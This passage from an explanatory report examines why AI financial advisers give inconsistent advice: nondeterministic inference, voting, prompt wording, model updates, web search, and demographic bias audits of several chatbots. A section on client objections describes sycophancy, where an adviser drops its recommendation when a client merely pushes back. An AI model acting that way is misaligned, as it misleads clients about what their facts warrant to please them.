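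Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software runs more slowly, because it can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. In a test on one graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

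The slowdown can also affect people who didn't ask for repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to about 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of up to 74%.

Researchers have since found methods that need less computation. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recompute it in blocks of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same. If a token differs, the server discards everything from that point and tries again. More than half of requests need no correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable can skip the check. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by checking only the tokens whose leading candidates have nearly equal scores.

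Zhao and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic but hold the batch size constant. Their system reads each prompt separately, then fills the batch with dummy entries when there are too few real requests. In one test with 32 requests, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with the padded batches. The system also generates each request's random numbers from a stored starting value, called a seed, so an adviser can sample at temperature 1 and still repeat its answer exactly.

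This guarantee holds only while the model, settings, hardware and software stay the same. A fixed seed also repeats whatever answer it produces, even if that isn't the adviser's most common one. If an adviser recommends 60% in seven draws out of ten but this seed gives 50%, the client will get 50% every time she sends that exact text. If she changes the request slightly, she may get a different answer, as with the contract-labelling model in the previous section.

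For most clients, exact repetition is probably not worth a much slower service. It is more useful for investigating complaints, because a firm that can reproduce a disputed answer can change one input at a time to find out what caused it. Gond and colleagues include auditing among the few tasks that require determinism, and suggest that its overhead may be why developers mostly use it only for debugging and verification.

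### Voting over several runs

An adviser can reduce the effect of randomness by having software ask the model the same question several times in separate sessions and give the client the most common answer. This doesn't require access to the temperature setting or the server.

Suppose the model chooses between two portfolios and picks its usual one with probability *p*. The chance that this portfolio wins a vote of five independent runs is

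*P* = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

The three terms are the probabilities of five, four and three votes for the usual portfolio. Two clients with identical facts, or one client who asks twice, then get the same recommendation with probability *P*² + (1 − *P*)².

| Chance of the usual answer in one run | Two single runs agree | Usual answer wins a vote of five | Two votes of five agree |
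|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Voting works well when the model already clearly favors one answer. If there are two possible answers and the model picks one with probability 0.6, it would take about 60 votes to get the same consistency as five votes at 0.8. At 0.5, no number of votes will help.

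Agliata and Hasso did not test voting in the portfolio study, but their data allow an estimate of its effect. Two sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 produced different portfolios about 8% of the time. Suppose the clients whose portfolios varied were spread evenly, from those who almost always got the same portfolio to those who got either of two equally often, which roughly fits the published figures. Voting over five runs would then reduce the disagreement to about 5%. This is a modest gain for five times as many runs, because so much of the remaining disagreement comes from clients for whom two portfolios are almost equally likely.

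The gain is larger when advice takes the form of a percentage. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, two sessions with GPT-5.2 typically differed by about 7 percentage points, and averaging five independent answers would cut that gap to about 3. The median is safer if the answers fall into separate groups, since averaging 20% and 95% gives a portfolio that neither answer recommended.

Voting can also correct the problem with temperature zero in the example above, where the most likely opening led to an unusual recommendation of 45%. A vote counts final recommendations, so 60% would usually win. But voting can't correct a mistake that most runs share. Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated its error about the kidney patient in all five sessions, so a vote would have produced the same error.

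An adviser should tell the client when her case is a close call, but five votes are too few to identify close calls reliably. A model that picks each of two answers half the time will produce a unanimous vote 6% of the time, and one that picks the same answer 80% of the time will produce a three-to-two split 26% of the time. An adviser who disclosed every three-to-two split could therefore tell a client that her case is borderline in one session and not in the next.

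A firm can avoid this by identifying close calls before any client asks. It could run a large set of test profiles 50 or 100 times each and record which ones get different recommendations. Every client whose facts are similar to those profiles would then get the same range and the same default.

### Different words for the same facts

Wording changes the probability of each answer. If the 45-year-old's more anxious wording lowers the adviser's usual recommendation from 60% to 45%, temperature zero and voting would still reliably produce 60% for the neutral wording and 45% for the anxious one.

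Bakshi and colleagues tested three rewordings of their prompt on 100 households. One told the model that it must act in the client's best interest, one had the client describe herself in the first person, and one asked for a division between stocks, bonds and cash. None much changed how strongly the models responded to a different risk answer. The effect grew by at most 2.5 points and shrank by at most 1.4. This supports their main result, but wording could still change the advice itself. If a rewording lowered every recommendation by 10 points, the gap between a household's two recommendations would stay the same.

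The simplest remedy is to keep the client's own wording out of the step that produces the recommendation. The software can ask for her age, goals and investment horizon, put the answers into a standard form, and send the model the same text for every client with the same facts. A firm can go further and have a fixed rule make the decision. As with the hybrid advisers, the software may still classify the same client differently, but she can check a form more easily than a portfolio.

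Answers vary more when information is missing, because the model may fill the gap differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their computer tasks to spell out what counted as success. The chance of three successes in a row rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for an agent built on GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. They took the missing details from the scripts that scored the tasks. Financial advice has no such scripts, so an adviser would have to ask the client for the missing details.

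#### Training on equivalent prompts

A developer can also train a model to give equivalent prompts equivalent answers. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried this with questions about jobs and investments. Each question had a male and a female version, which differed only in phrases such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". The questions came from a set of 870 based on real enquiries on sites such as Reddit and Quora.

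Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a group of prompts, a formula gives each answer a reward *R*, and the software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*Â* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Training makes answers with a positive *Â* more likely and those with a negative *Â* less likely. A penalty for differing too much from the original model keeps the changes small.

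The reward combines two goals:

*R* = *αH* + *βF*, with *α* + *β* = 1

*H* is meant to measure how informative an answer is. It is the entropy of the symbols in the text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and is high when the answer uses many different symbols about equally often. *F* measures stability. It equals 1 when the answers to the male and female versions have the same entropy, and falls as the gap grows. Without *H*, the model could earn a high reward by giving everyone the same empty reply.

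Prabhune and colleagues trained a very small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and compared the average entropy of its answers to new questions before and after training.

| Questions | Model | Male version | Female version | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Original | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Trained | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment | Original | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
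| Investment | Trained | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant to begin with, so part of the improvement could be chance. The number of individual questions with a significant gap fell from two to none among the 25 about jobs, but rose from one to two among the 26 about investment, where about one would be significant by chance alone.

A bigger problem is that entropy doesn't measure what the model recommends. "Buy stocks, not bonds" and "buy bonds, not stocks" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy. A model could give every man the first recommendation and every woman the second and still get a perfect score for stability. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make texts more alike by a chosen measure, but not whether the advice became more consistent.

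A better reward for investment advice would compare the recommended stock allocations directly. It would also need pairs of prompts that differ in a material fact, and would reward the model for changing its advice by an appropriate amount.

### When the client objects

An AI model recommends 60% stocks and the client replies, "Are you sure? That seems like a lot." She has given no new information about her finances, so the recommendation should stay the same. If the model now suggests 45%, it is being sycophantic, meaning it gives people the answers they seem to want. One likely reason is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

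A client's objection becomes part of the prompt, so it affects the answer as other changes in wording do, but in a predictable direction. It will push nervous clients towards caution and confident ones towards risk, so two clients with the same facts can get increasingly different advice over the course of a conversation.

But an adviser shouldn't ignore objections, because some contain material facts. A tester could give the adviser three different replies to the same recommendation:

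- "Are you sure?"
- "My brother-in-law says 60% is far too high."
- "I forgot to mention that I need half of this money in two years."

Only the third reply should change the advice. The second is harder to judge than it looks, because a client who repeats her brother-in-law's opinion may be hinting that she could not bear the losses. A good adviser might ask her about that before changing the advice.

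Consistency training can use the same scripts. The developer records the model's recommendation before an objection and rewards the model for repeating it after an objection that adds no new facts, such as the one about the brother-in-law. A model trained only on these objections might also learn to ignore new facts, such as the house purchase, so the training set needs scripts with new facts too.

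The finance experiments described here offer no evidence on how well this works. Prabhune and colleagues started a new conversation for every prompt, and Bakshi and colleagues tested the effect of wording with single requests. An adviser could do very well in both experiments and still change its recommendation at the first sign of a client's displeasure.

### New models, routing and search results

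A client who returns after three months may be talking to a different model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several differences from Claude Opus 5 that take effect even if a developer updates only the model's name. The default reasoning effort is now medium instead of high, and the new model tends to reason for longer at the same effort setting. A developer who never chose an effort level therefore gets both changes at once. Anthropic advises developers to set the level explicitly and repeat their tests.

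Settings can also disappear when a model is withdrawn, so a firm that used a low temperature to make its advice more consistent may have to find another method. In the forum thread about temperature, a developer using GPT-4o mini complained that the suggested replacement, GPT-5 nano, was not really a replacement.

A developer can avoid the most visible changes caused by updates to a model or its default settings by pinning the version. This means requesting a specific release, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16, and setting every option that has a default. Some changes can still occur, since a provider can alter how it runs a model without renaming it. Pinning also preserves the old model's mistakes, and the provider may eventually retire that model.

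Sometimes the model changes from one request to the next. A service may route easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Anthropic also lets developers retry a request on another model if a safety filter declines it. Switching models could have a larger effect than sampling. In the portfolio study, the usual recommendations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed for about a quarter of clients. If a service picked one of these two models at random for each request, a client who asked twice would get different portfolios about 13% of the time, even if each model always gave that client the same answer.

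Switching in the middle of a conversation can also remove information. Reasoning that one OpenAI model produced earlier in the conversation is available only to models from the same family, and Anthropic has similar limits. The new model can read what the client and the adviser wrote, but it may have to work out again why the adviser settled on 60%. A firm should therefore keep each client on one model for the length of a conversation, and record which model gave the advice. (Stored conversations can themselves change later advice.)

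#### Testing before an update

Before a firm adopts a new model, it can run a regression test, which software developers use to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The firm would give the old and new models the same client profiles and compare their recommendations.

Suppose the test uses 300 profiles and asks each model about each one five times. If repeated answers for one client have a standard deviation of 4 points, the two models' averages for that client will differ by about 2 points by chance. A difference of more than 5 points is worth checking, although about 15 of the 300 profiles will exceed this limit by chance. The average change across all profiles has a standard error of only about 0.15 points, so the test would detect a new model that recommends half a point more in stocks overall.

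The firm needs both results, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The test should also include some known close calls and some pairs of profiles that differ in a material fact. With only easy cases, it could fail to show that a new model is more consistent because it responds less to differences between clients.

A changed recommendation may be an improvement, since the firm presumably wants the new model because it is better. But someone should decide whether it is before clients receive it. If the firm adopts the change, it should tell returning clients that the adviser has changed, so they don't conclude that something is wrong with their finances.

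#### Advice based on web searches

An AI adviser that searches the web adds the pages it finds to its prompt. Two searches on the same afternoon may return different articles, and the advice may differ if one article is more pessimistic about stocks. Prabhune and colleagues note that rewording a question can change the answer even when the model has the same documents.

Small differences in presentation may also matter. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screens their agents used. The chance of three successes in a row fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, although the drop for GPT-5 was not statistically significant. Operating a computer is quite different from reading a financial article, so this is only weak evidence about advice.

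The firm can limit the search to a fixed list of sources, save a dated copy of each page and cite the date in its advice. If the recommendation changes from 60% to 55%, the firm can then check whether an interest rate or a tax rule changed between the two sessions. Such a change may justify new advice, but if only the choice of articles differs, the firm should correct the search.

| Cause | Remedy | What remains |
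|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature zero or a fixed seed; voting over several runs | Many models don't offer temperature; a fixed answer may be an unusual one; voting costs more and can't settle close calls |
| Rounding and batch size | Batch-invariant computation, padded batches or checking the tokens | Slower service; no guarantee after a change of hardware or software |
| Wording | A standard form for the client's facts; training on equivalent prompts | Errors in filling in the form; little evidence that training steadies the recommendation itself |
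| Objections from the client | Training and tests with both empty objections and new facts | A model may become stubborn; the finance experiments did not test this |
| Model updates and routing | Pinned versions, explicit settings, one model per conversation, regression tests | Providers can change or retire a pinned model; someone must judge whether new advice is better |
| Search results | A fixed list of sources with dated copies | The model may still read the same page differently; real changes in the facts should change the advice |

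## Do similar clients get similar advice?

Fixed seeds, pinned versions and voting help an adviser give one client consistent answers, but they don't control how much those answers differ from the ones a similar client gets.

An adviser may recommend different portfolios to clients with the same finances and plans, or nearly the same portfolio to clients who need different ones. On current evidence, the first problem is small when the adviser has a complete client profile, and probably larger when clients describe themselves in their own words. The second problem is easier to find. For example, in several OpenAI models, the recommended stock allocation depends largely on one questionnaire answer.

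### Seven chatbots, three households

A study by Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) in the *Journal of Financial Planning* drew press attention for its finding that chatbots vary their advice by race and gender. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity how much a 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000 should keep for emergencies, how much a retired 67-year-old should withdraw from savings each year, and how another 30-year-old, with a low risk tolerance, should invest $300,000. They then repeated the prompts, changing only the person's race or gender. According to Quartz (2026), they used the free version of each chatbot and sent every prompt within one week in August 2025.

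Quartz, the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* and White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, between them report these results:

| Question | Range across chatbots | Differences by race or gender |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency savings | $19,500 to $37,500 | ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more to women and African Americans; Claude recommended $37,500 to everyone |
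| Yearly withdrawals | 4% to 5% of savings | The reports conflict |
| Portfolio | 15% to 40% in stocks; Gemini declined to answer | DeepSeek recommended 75% bonds to the African American man and 30% to the white man and white woman; Meta AI recommended the most stocks to the African American man and the most bonds to the white woman |

The University of Georgia reports that all seven chatbots recommended a 4% withdrawal rate to everyone. White reports that two of them recommended 5%, while Quartz reports that two recommended 5% to some demographic profiles and 4% to others. Only Quartz's version would mean that similar clients got different advice.

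None of these reports mentions that the researchers sent any prompt more than once. If they didn't, some of the differences may be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot ignores race and gender completely. For the cautious 30-year-old, it recommends mostly bonds 80% of the time and a more even mix 20% of the time. If it answers once for each of three demographic profiles, there is a 48% chance that the three answers won't all match. With six such chatbots, there is a 98% chance that at least one gives different advice to different profiles, and a 65% chance that at least one gives the African American man different advice while giving the other two the same advice.

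DeepSeek's 45-point gap is hard to dismiss entirely as chance, since Bakshi and colleagues found gaps of only 0.6 to 4.2 points in stock share between identical prompts. But they tested newer models on a more tightly specified task. DeepSeek gave the African American man the safest portfolio, while Meta AI gave him the one with the most stocks, so bias in one direction doesn't easily explain both results. The models could have opposite biases, or both results could be due to chance.

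Repeating each prompt a few times would help a lot. Suppose DeepSeek answered five times for each man, and recommended 75% bonds every time for the African American man and 30% every time for the white man. If race made no difference, a split this complete would occur less than 1% of the time.

Quartz reports that the range of emergency savings across chatbots was statistically significant, which supports the claim that the choice of chatbot matters. This doesn't establish whether any one chatbot treats Black and white clients differently. Testing that requires comparing the gap between the two groups with that chatbot's own variation.

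### Names attached to a complete profile

The portfolio experiment in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* included repeats and used a thousand client profiles instead of three. The profiles signalled gender and ethnicity through the client's name, such as Sarah Anderson or Jamal Washington, and stated the client's risk tolerance, investment horizon, goal, income and family situation.

Most of the advice depended on the financial facts. Risk tolerance and horizon mattered most to all three models. Income mattered less, but an income of $300,000 instead of $50,000 still multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 10.0 for GPT-5.5, 5.2 for Gemini and 2.8 for Claude. The corresponding figures for gender and ethnicity are much closer to 1, which would mean no effect:

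| Client, compared with an otherwise identical one | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.44* |
| Black, compared with white | 0.90 | 0.69* | 1.09 |
| Hispanic, compared with white | 0.72 | 0.63* | 0.95 |
| Asian, compared with white | 0.80 | 0.67* | 1.01 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.)

Claude recommended riskier portfolios to women than to men, the reverse of the usual stereotype. In the earlier example of a 45-year-old man with 30 years to retirement, Agliata and Hasso estimate that giving the client a woman's name raises Claude's chance of recommending the aggressive portfolio from 17% to 23%. Gemini's chance of recommending it falls from 37% to between 27% and 29% if the man is Black, Hispanic or Asian instead of white.

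The asterisks may overstate how significant the effects are. The separate regression for each model uses all 5,000 answers, five per client, and the paper describes no adjustment for those five being mostly copies of each other. In the worst case, where the five carry no more information than one, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and Claude's gender effect would have a *p*-value of about 0.08 instead of less than 0.001. The right figure lies somewhere between the two. Gemini's ethnicity effect is more fragile, because standard errors only 14% larger would make it non-significant, even before any correction for testing several traits.

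The researchers also ran Gemini once per client at temperature zero, which avoids the double counting. The ethnicity gaps were in the same direction and somewhat larger, but not statistically significant. The effect may well be real, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

Gemini's three ethnicity effects are also no larger than the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. For a single ethnic group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.59, or 0.63 in the other direction. When a true effect is near or below that limit, it tends to reach significance only if chance has made it look larger, so significant estimates of this size often overstate the effect. The limits for Claude were lower, at 1.30 for gender and about 1.45 for an ethnic group. Claude's ethnicity result is therefore the most reassuring in the table, although smaller effects remain possible.

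Each combination of gender and ethnicity also had only one name. If a model treats Keisha Washington differently from Sarah Anderson, it may be reacting to something else the name suggests, such as age or social class. Twenty names per group would have reduced this problem. When Agliata and Hasso compared the models directly, this time adjusting for the repeated answers, the models did not differ significantly in how they treated gender and ethnicity, so the table is poor evidence that Claude treats women differently than GPT-5.5 does.

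### When clients write their own prompts

Real clients rarely supply nine labelled facts. Choukhmane and colleagues used prompts that men and women had written to simulate what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives. They ran the simulation once with the men's prompts and once with the women's, replacing details such as age, income and savings with those of the simulated person. Job losses and market returns were the same in both runs.

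The advice for the simulated women put 3.48 percentage points less in risky assets, mostly stock funds, than the advice for the simulated men. By age 60 the women had $59,890 (about 4%) less than the men, although the advice had them saving almost the same amount.

To find out where the gap came from, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some prompts by women now carried a man's label, and the reverse. They then fitted the equation

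*Y* = *β*_D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + *β*_S × (the label says woman) + *δ*

where *Y* is the recommended share in risky assets, each bracket equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and *δ* is an average for people of similar age, income and employment status. The first coefficient measures the effect of what women write, whatever the label. The second measures the effect of the label on the same text.

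| Source of the gap | Effect on the share in risky assets |
|---|---|
| A woman wrote the prompt (*β*_D) | −0.92 points |
| The label says "woman" (*β*_S) | −0.54 points |
| Both | −1.46 points |

So 63% of the gap comes from the prompts and 37% from the model. These shares apply to the 1.46-point gap, not the larger 3.48-point one, because the second experiment excluded every prompt in which the writer had already mentioned gender. Women mentioned it more often than men, and the gap was larger among those prompts. The true effect of gender is therefore probably bigger than this experiment suggests, but its split between client and model is unknown.

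An effect of 0.54 percentage points shifts $540 of a $100,000 portfolio. Two sessions with the same client typically differ by about 7 points, so a woman could not detect the gender label's effect by asking again as a man. The label would still shift the average advice to women in one direction, which random variation would not do. Human advisers are not clearly better. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research that also finds gender differences in professional advice, partly because of what clients ask and partly because of what advisers recommend.

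GPT-5.2 gave more cautious advice to clients labelled as women, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave bolder advice to clients with women's names. The experiments used different models, signalled gender differently and included different amounts of financial detail, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Still, together they show that AI advisers do not always steer women towards safer choices.

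### Is a gap caused by the prompt inconsistent?

If gender is not a material fact, the 0.54-point difference is a clear failure of cross-client consistency, because nothing else in the text changed. The 0.92-point difference is harder to classify.

Women wrote more often about debt, bank deposits and credit unions, and men more often about stocks and investment strategies. A client who mentions debt should get different advice, because paying off a credit card at 20% interest is usually better than buying stocks. A question about bank deposits may mean that the client wants safety, or only that deposits are what she knows about.

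In the same study, prompts by people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended saving less. It is hard to see why experience with chatbots should affect how much someone saves. Prompts by people with low financial literacy led to 2.35 points less in risky assets and about 4% less wealth. Recommending fewer stocks to this group is easier to justify, since someone who doesn't understand how far stocks can fall may sell at the worst moment. But an adviser could explain this risk to the client instead of quietly recommending fewer stocks.

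A tester could separate facts from phrasing by rewriting each prompt. One version would present a woman's facts in a typical man's phrasing, and the other would present a man's facts in a typical woman's phrasing. The advice would be inconsistent if it changed with the phrasing, but if it changed with the facts, the gap might be justified, unless the men had forgotten to mention similar debts.

Suppose a man and a woman each owe $8,000 on a credit card, but only she mentions it. GPT-5.2 tells her to pay it off and tells him to buy an index fund. Both answers are sensible given what each client wrote, but two materially identical clients have received different advice. The adviser can fix this by asking everyone about debt before recommending anything. Sending the same standard prompt for everyone would also remove the difference, but if the prompt left out debt, both clients would get the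 worse advice.

When similar clients get different advice because their prompts differ, the model is not always at fault, but it is partly responsible if it answers without asking for obvious missing facts.

### One answer decides most of the portfolio

The concern so far has been that similar clients get different advice. Ross and Lo looked for the opposite failure, which they call heuristic collapse. In this failure, an adviser receives a full profile but bases its recommendation on one or two facts and hardly uses the rest.

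Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. The profiles covered age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, horizon and several other facts. Each model had to choose products, assign percentages and explain its choice. They then grouped the products into seven classes, such as stocks and bonds. For each class, they built a surrogate, the simpler imitation model described earlier.

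The surrogate was either a weighted sum of facts about the client or a random forest, whichever predicted the recommendations better. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides the clients by some fact ("Is her risk tolerance aggressive?") so that the recommendations within each group become more alike. A fact's importance is how much its divisions reduce the variation in recommendations within groups.

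Suppose that splitting clients by risk tolerance reduces the variation in recommended stock shares by 300 units, while splitting them by horizon reduces it by 60, by age 30 and by income 10. These reductions are 75%, 15%, 7.5% and 2.5% of the total. Squaring these percentages and adding them gives a feature concentration of 0.59. Dividing 1 by 0.59 gives a rough count of the facts in use, which is 1.7 here, although the adviser received four. If the four reductions were equal, the count would be 4.

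For GPT-4o's recommendations on stocks, the concentration was 0.78, equivalent to 1.3 facts. Risk tolerance alone had 88.2% of the weight. The newer models relied on it less, but it was still the most important fact for stocks in every one of them:

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in stock share | Same, with web search | Similarity of clients' portfolios | Same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
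| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

(In their main text, Ross and Lo give the range without web search as 57% to 88%, which doesn't quite match these detailed results.)

This is a failure because a client's stated risk tolerance describes only her *willingness* to take risk. Her *capacity* for risk depends on whether she could afford the loss, given her savings, debts, income and when she needs the money. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice must consider both. A 70-year-old who calls herself aggressive but needs her savings in three years is willing to take risk but has little capacity for it. An adviser that relies almost entirely on stated risk tolerance will recommend about as many stocks to her as to an aggressive 30-year-old.

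Ross and Lo claim only that the right rule can't depend on a single answer. Fieberg and colleagues, whom they cite, found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance across 32 models and considered it broadly appropriate, because portfolio theory gives a large role to a client's attitude to risk.

Concentration alone can't settle that dispute, because sometimes one fact should decide the advice. In GPT-4o's advice on tax-advantaged accounts, 83.8% of the weight fell on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to anyone else, so high concentration is reasonable here. The case against the models is stronger for stocks, where horizon and savings plainly matter too.

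The collapse also didn't appear in the portfolio experiment by Agliata and Hasso, where horizon was nearly as influential as risk tolerance. They measured each fact's influence by how much worse their regression predicted the advice without it. Leaving out horizon worsened the predictions 91% as much as leaving out risk tolerance for Claude Opus 4.7, 77% as much for GPT-5.5 and 67% as much for Gemini. Those models were newer than most of the ones Ross and Lo tested, but the task was also easier, with fewer facts to weigh and only three portfolios, whose worst past losses were printed in the prompt. A model may use a client's horizon sensibly when choosing among three such options but neglect it when building a portfolio from 20 products.

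Current models can still do this at the extreme, as Bakshi and colleagues found with households unwilling to take any risk.

### Does web search make advice more personal?

Web search gives the model more information about markets and products, but that information is the same for every client.

Ross and Lo ran each model again and required it to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. (When search was optional, the models never used it.) The portfolios became better diversified. In the GPT-5.4 family, they also became more alike across clients, probably because the searches led to the same current products.

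GPT-5.4's average similarity score (the weighted Jaccard measure described earlier) rose from 0.36 to 0.43. For portfolios of equal size, this means the share of money two clients had in the same places rose from roughly 53% to 60%. There is no correct score, because many people with quite different lives could reasonably own the same index fund. But the clients were no more alike in the second run, so the increase came from the search.

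A low score doesn't prove that advice is personal either. GPT-4o had the most varied portfolios but relied most heavily on risk tolerance. One explanation is that the score counts two funds as entirely different even if they hold nearly the same stocks, such as an S&P 500 fund and a total US market fund. Another is that GPT-4o chose among similar funds partly at random. Ross and Lo report no repeated runs, so we can't tell from their results whether the variety serves the client or is noise.

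It is unclear whether search makes the models rely less on risk tolerance. With search, the weight of risk tolerance in the stock share fell for three models and rose for GPT-5.4 Mini. The paper's text also reports that GPT-4o's concentration for stocks rose by 16% with search, which contradicts the fall from 88.2% to 80.8% in its appendix. The evidence is clearer for cash and savings, where the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's advice fell from 82.4% to 42.1%.

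Explanations are a poor guide to how far advice is tailored to the client. Two other models compared GPT-5.4's explanations with and without search, and rated the ones with search as deeper in 83% of cases. In their assessments, these explanations also discussed the client's debts, access to cash and taxes more explicitly. Yet the portfolios from the same runs were more alike with search. A client who reads an explanation that discusses her debts will naturally assume that they affected the recommended percentages, and she has no way to check.

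### Which facts should count, and who decides?

Identifying either failure requires a list of material facts. Agliata and Hasso sort their nine attributes into three groups: those that should affect the advice (risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income), those that should not (gender and ethnicity), and those that fall in between (age, family situation and type of employment).

Age shows why the middle group is difficult. These are their estimates of the chance that a man with moderate risk tolerance, a high income and a 30-year horizon gets the aggressive portfolio:

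| Age | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9% | 55% | 26% |
| 45 | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| 62 | 2% | 35% | 5% |

All three men have the same 30-year horizon, so one can argue that the horizon already accounts for age and the models are counting it twice. But a 62-year-old who plans for 30 years may not live that long, and he has fewer working years in which to make up a loss. Anyone who accepts those reasons for caution still has to decide at what ages the advice should become more cautious. Gemini's advice does so mostly before 45, and Claude's mostly after.

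Dependants raise the same question. All three models recommended less risk to parents, who have more to lose if the portfolio collapses. But a parent who states a moderate risk tolerance has presumably already taken the children into account.

Women's longer lives would support Claude's bolder advice to them, but their lower average self-reported risk tolerance could equally support GPT-5.2's more cautious advice. Since there is a plausible argument for either direction, having one isn't enough to justify the difference. The risk tolerance argument also fails whenever the client has stated her own risk tolerance, as every client in the portfolio experiment had.

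Chatterjee, a researcher on the seven-chatbot study, offers a similar explanation for the larger emergency funds. In the University of Georgia release, he suggests that a model's advice might reflect an assumption that a man from a minority would need longer to find a new job. If that assumption is accurate, a larger fund could protect him. It could also keep money in cash that he would rather invest, because of other people's experience rather than his own. The adviser could set the amount using his answers about how secure his job is and how long his last search took, without considering race.

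The same approach works for most proxies. If a trait matters only because of what it suggests about a client, the adviser should ask about that directly and give the trait no weight. Life expectancy is the hardest case because clients can't report it, but questions about health and family history are more informative than gender alone.

Regulators don't specify how much each fact about a client should affect the advice. In a general chat assistant, training determines this, and the provider may not know the result. A firm that sells advice could do better by publishing a list of the facts it considers material, with rough limits on how much each may change a recommendation, and then testing its system against those limits. People would dispute some of the entries, which they can't do now because no such list is published.

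### Steadier advice can widen the gap

Repeating a question reveals neither failure. For example, the surrogate predicted 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock recommendations from facts about the client, so random noise can account for at most about 12%. In a repeat test on these clients, GPT-4o would therefore have had a respectable intraclass correlation of roughly 0.88 or more, even though its recommendations depended on little besides one of the client's answers. An adviser that looked up the stock share in a four-row table, with one row for each level of risk tolerance, would get a perfect score.

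Differences based on irrelevant traits can be just as repeatable, and removing random variation may even make them larger. The estimates for Gemini and the 45-year-old man are uncertain, but if they are treated as the chances in a single session, he gets the aggressive portfolio 36.5% of the time if he is white and 26.6% if he is Hispanic. If the provider used the majority answer from five runs to make the advice steadier, the less common answer would come up less often, and these chances would fall to 26% and 12%. Two sessions with the white client would then agree 62% of the time instead of 54%, and two with the Hispanic client 79% instead of 61%. Both clients would get more consistent advice, but the gap between their chances would grow from 10 points to 14.

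## What if the client's own answers change?

The OpenAI models tested by Ross and Lo based most of a portfolio on one questionnaire answer. If a client changes that answer only because she misread a statement or saw gloomy news that morning, an adviser that works this way will change her portfolio for no good reason.

Bakshi and colleagues measured how much such changes affect advice. Their audit is an October 2026 preprint by four independent researchers, and other teams have had little time to check it. They used Claude to help write the analysis code and the text, although two Claude models were among those they tested. They released the code and every reply, so anyone can redo the calculations.

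### The same question, two years later

Interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances questioned the same American households in 2007 and 2009. Both times they asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take when saving or investing, with four possible answers from substantial risk to none. Bakshi and colleagues kept the 3,712 households in which the same person answered twice. Of these people, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

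The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some of these people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer moved only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, so the crisis didn't shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

A second dataset comes from outside the crisis period. In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of participants changed their rating by two points or more.

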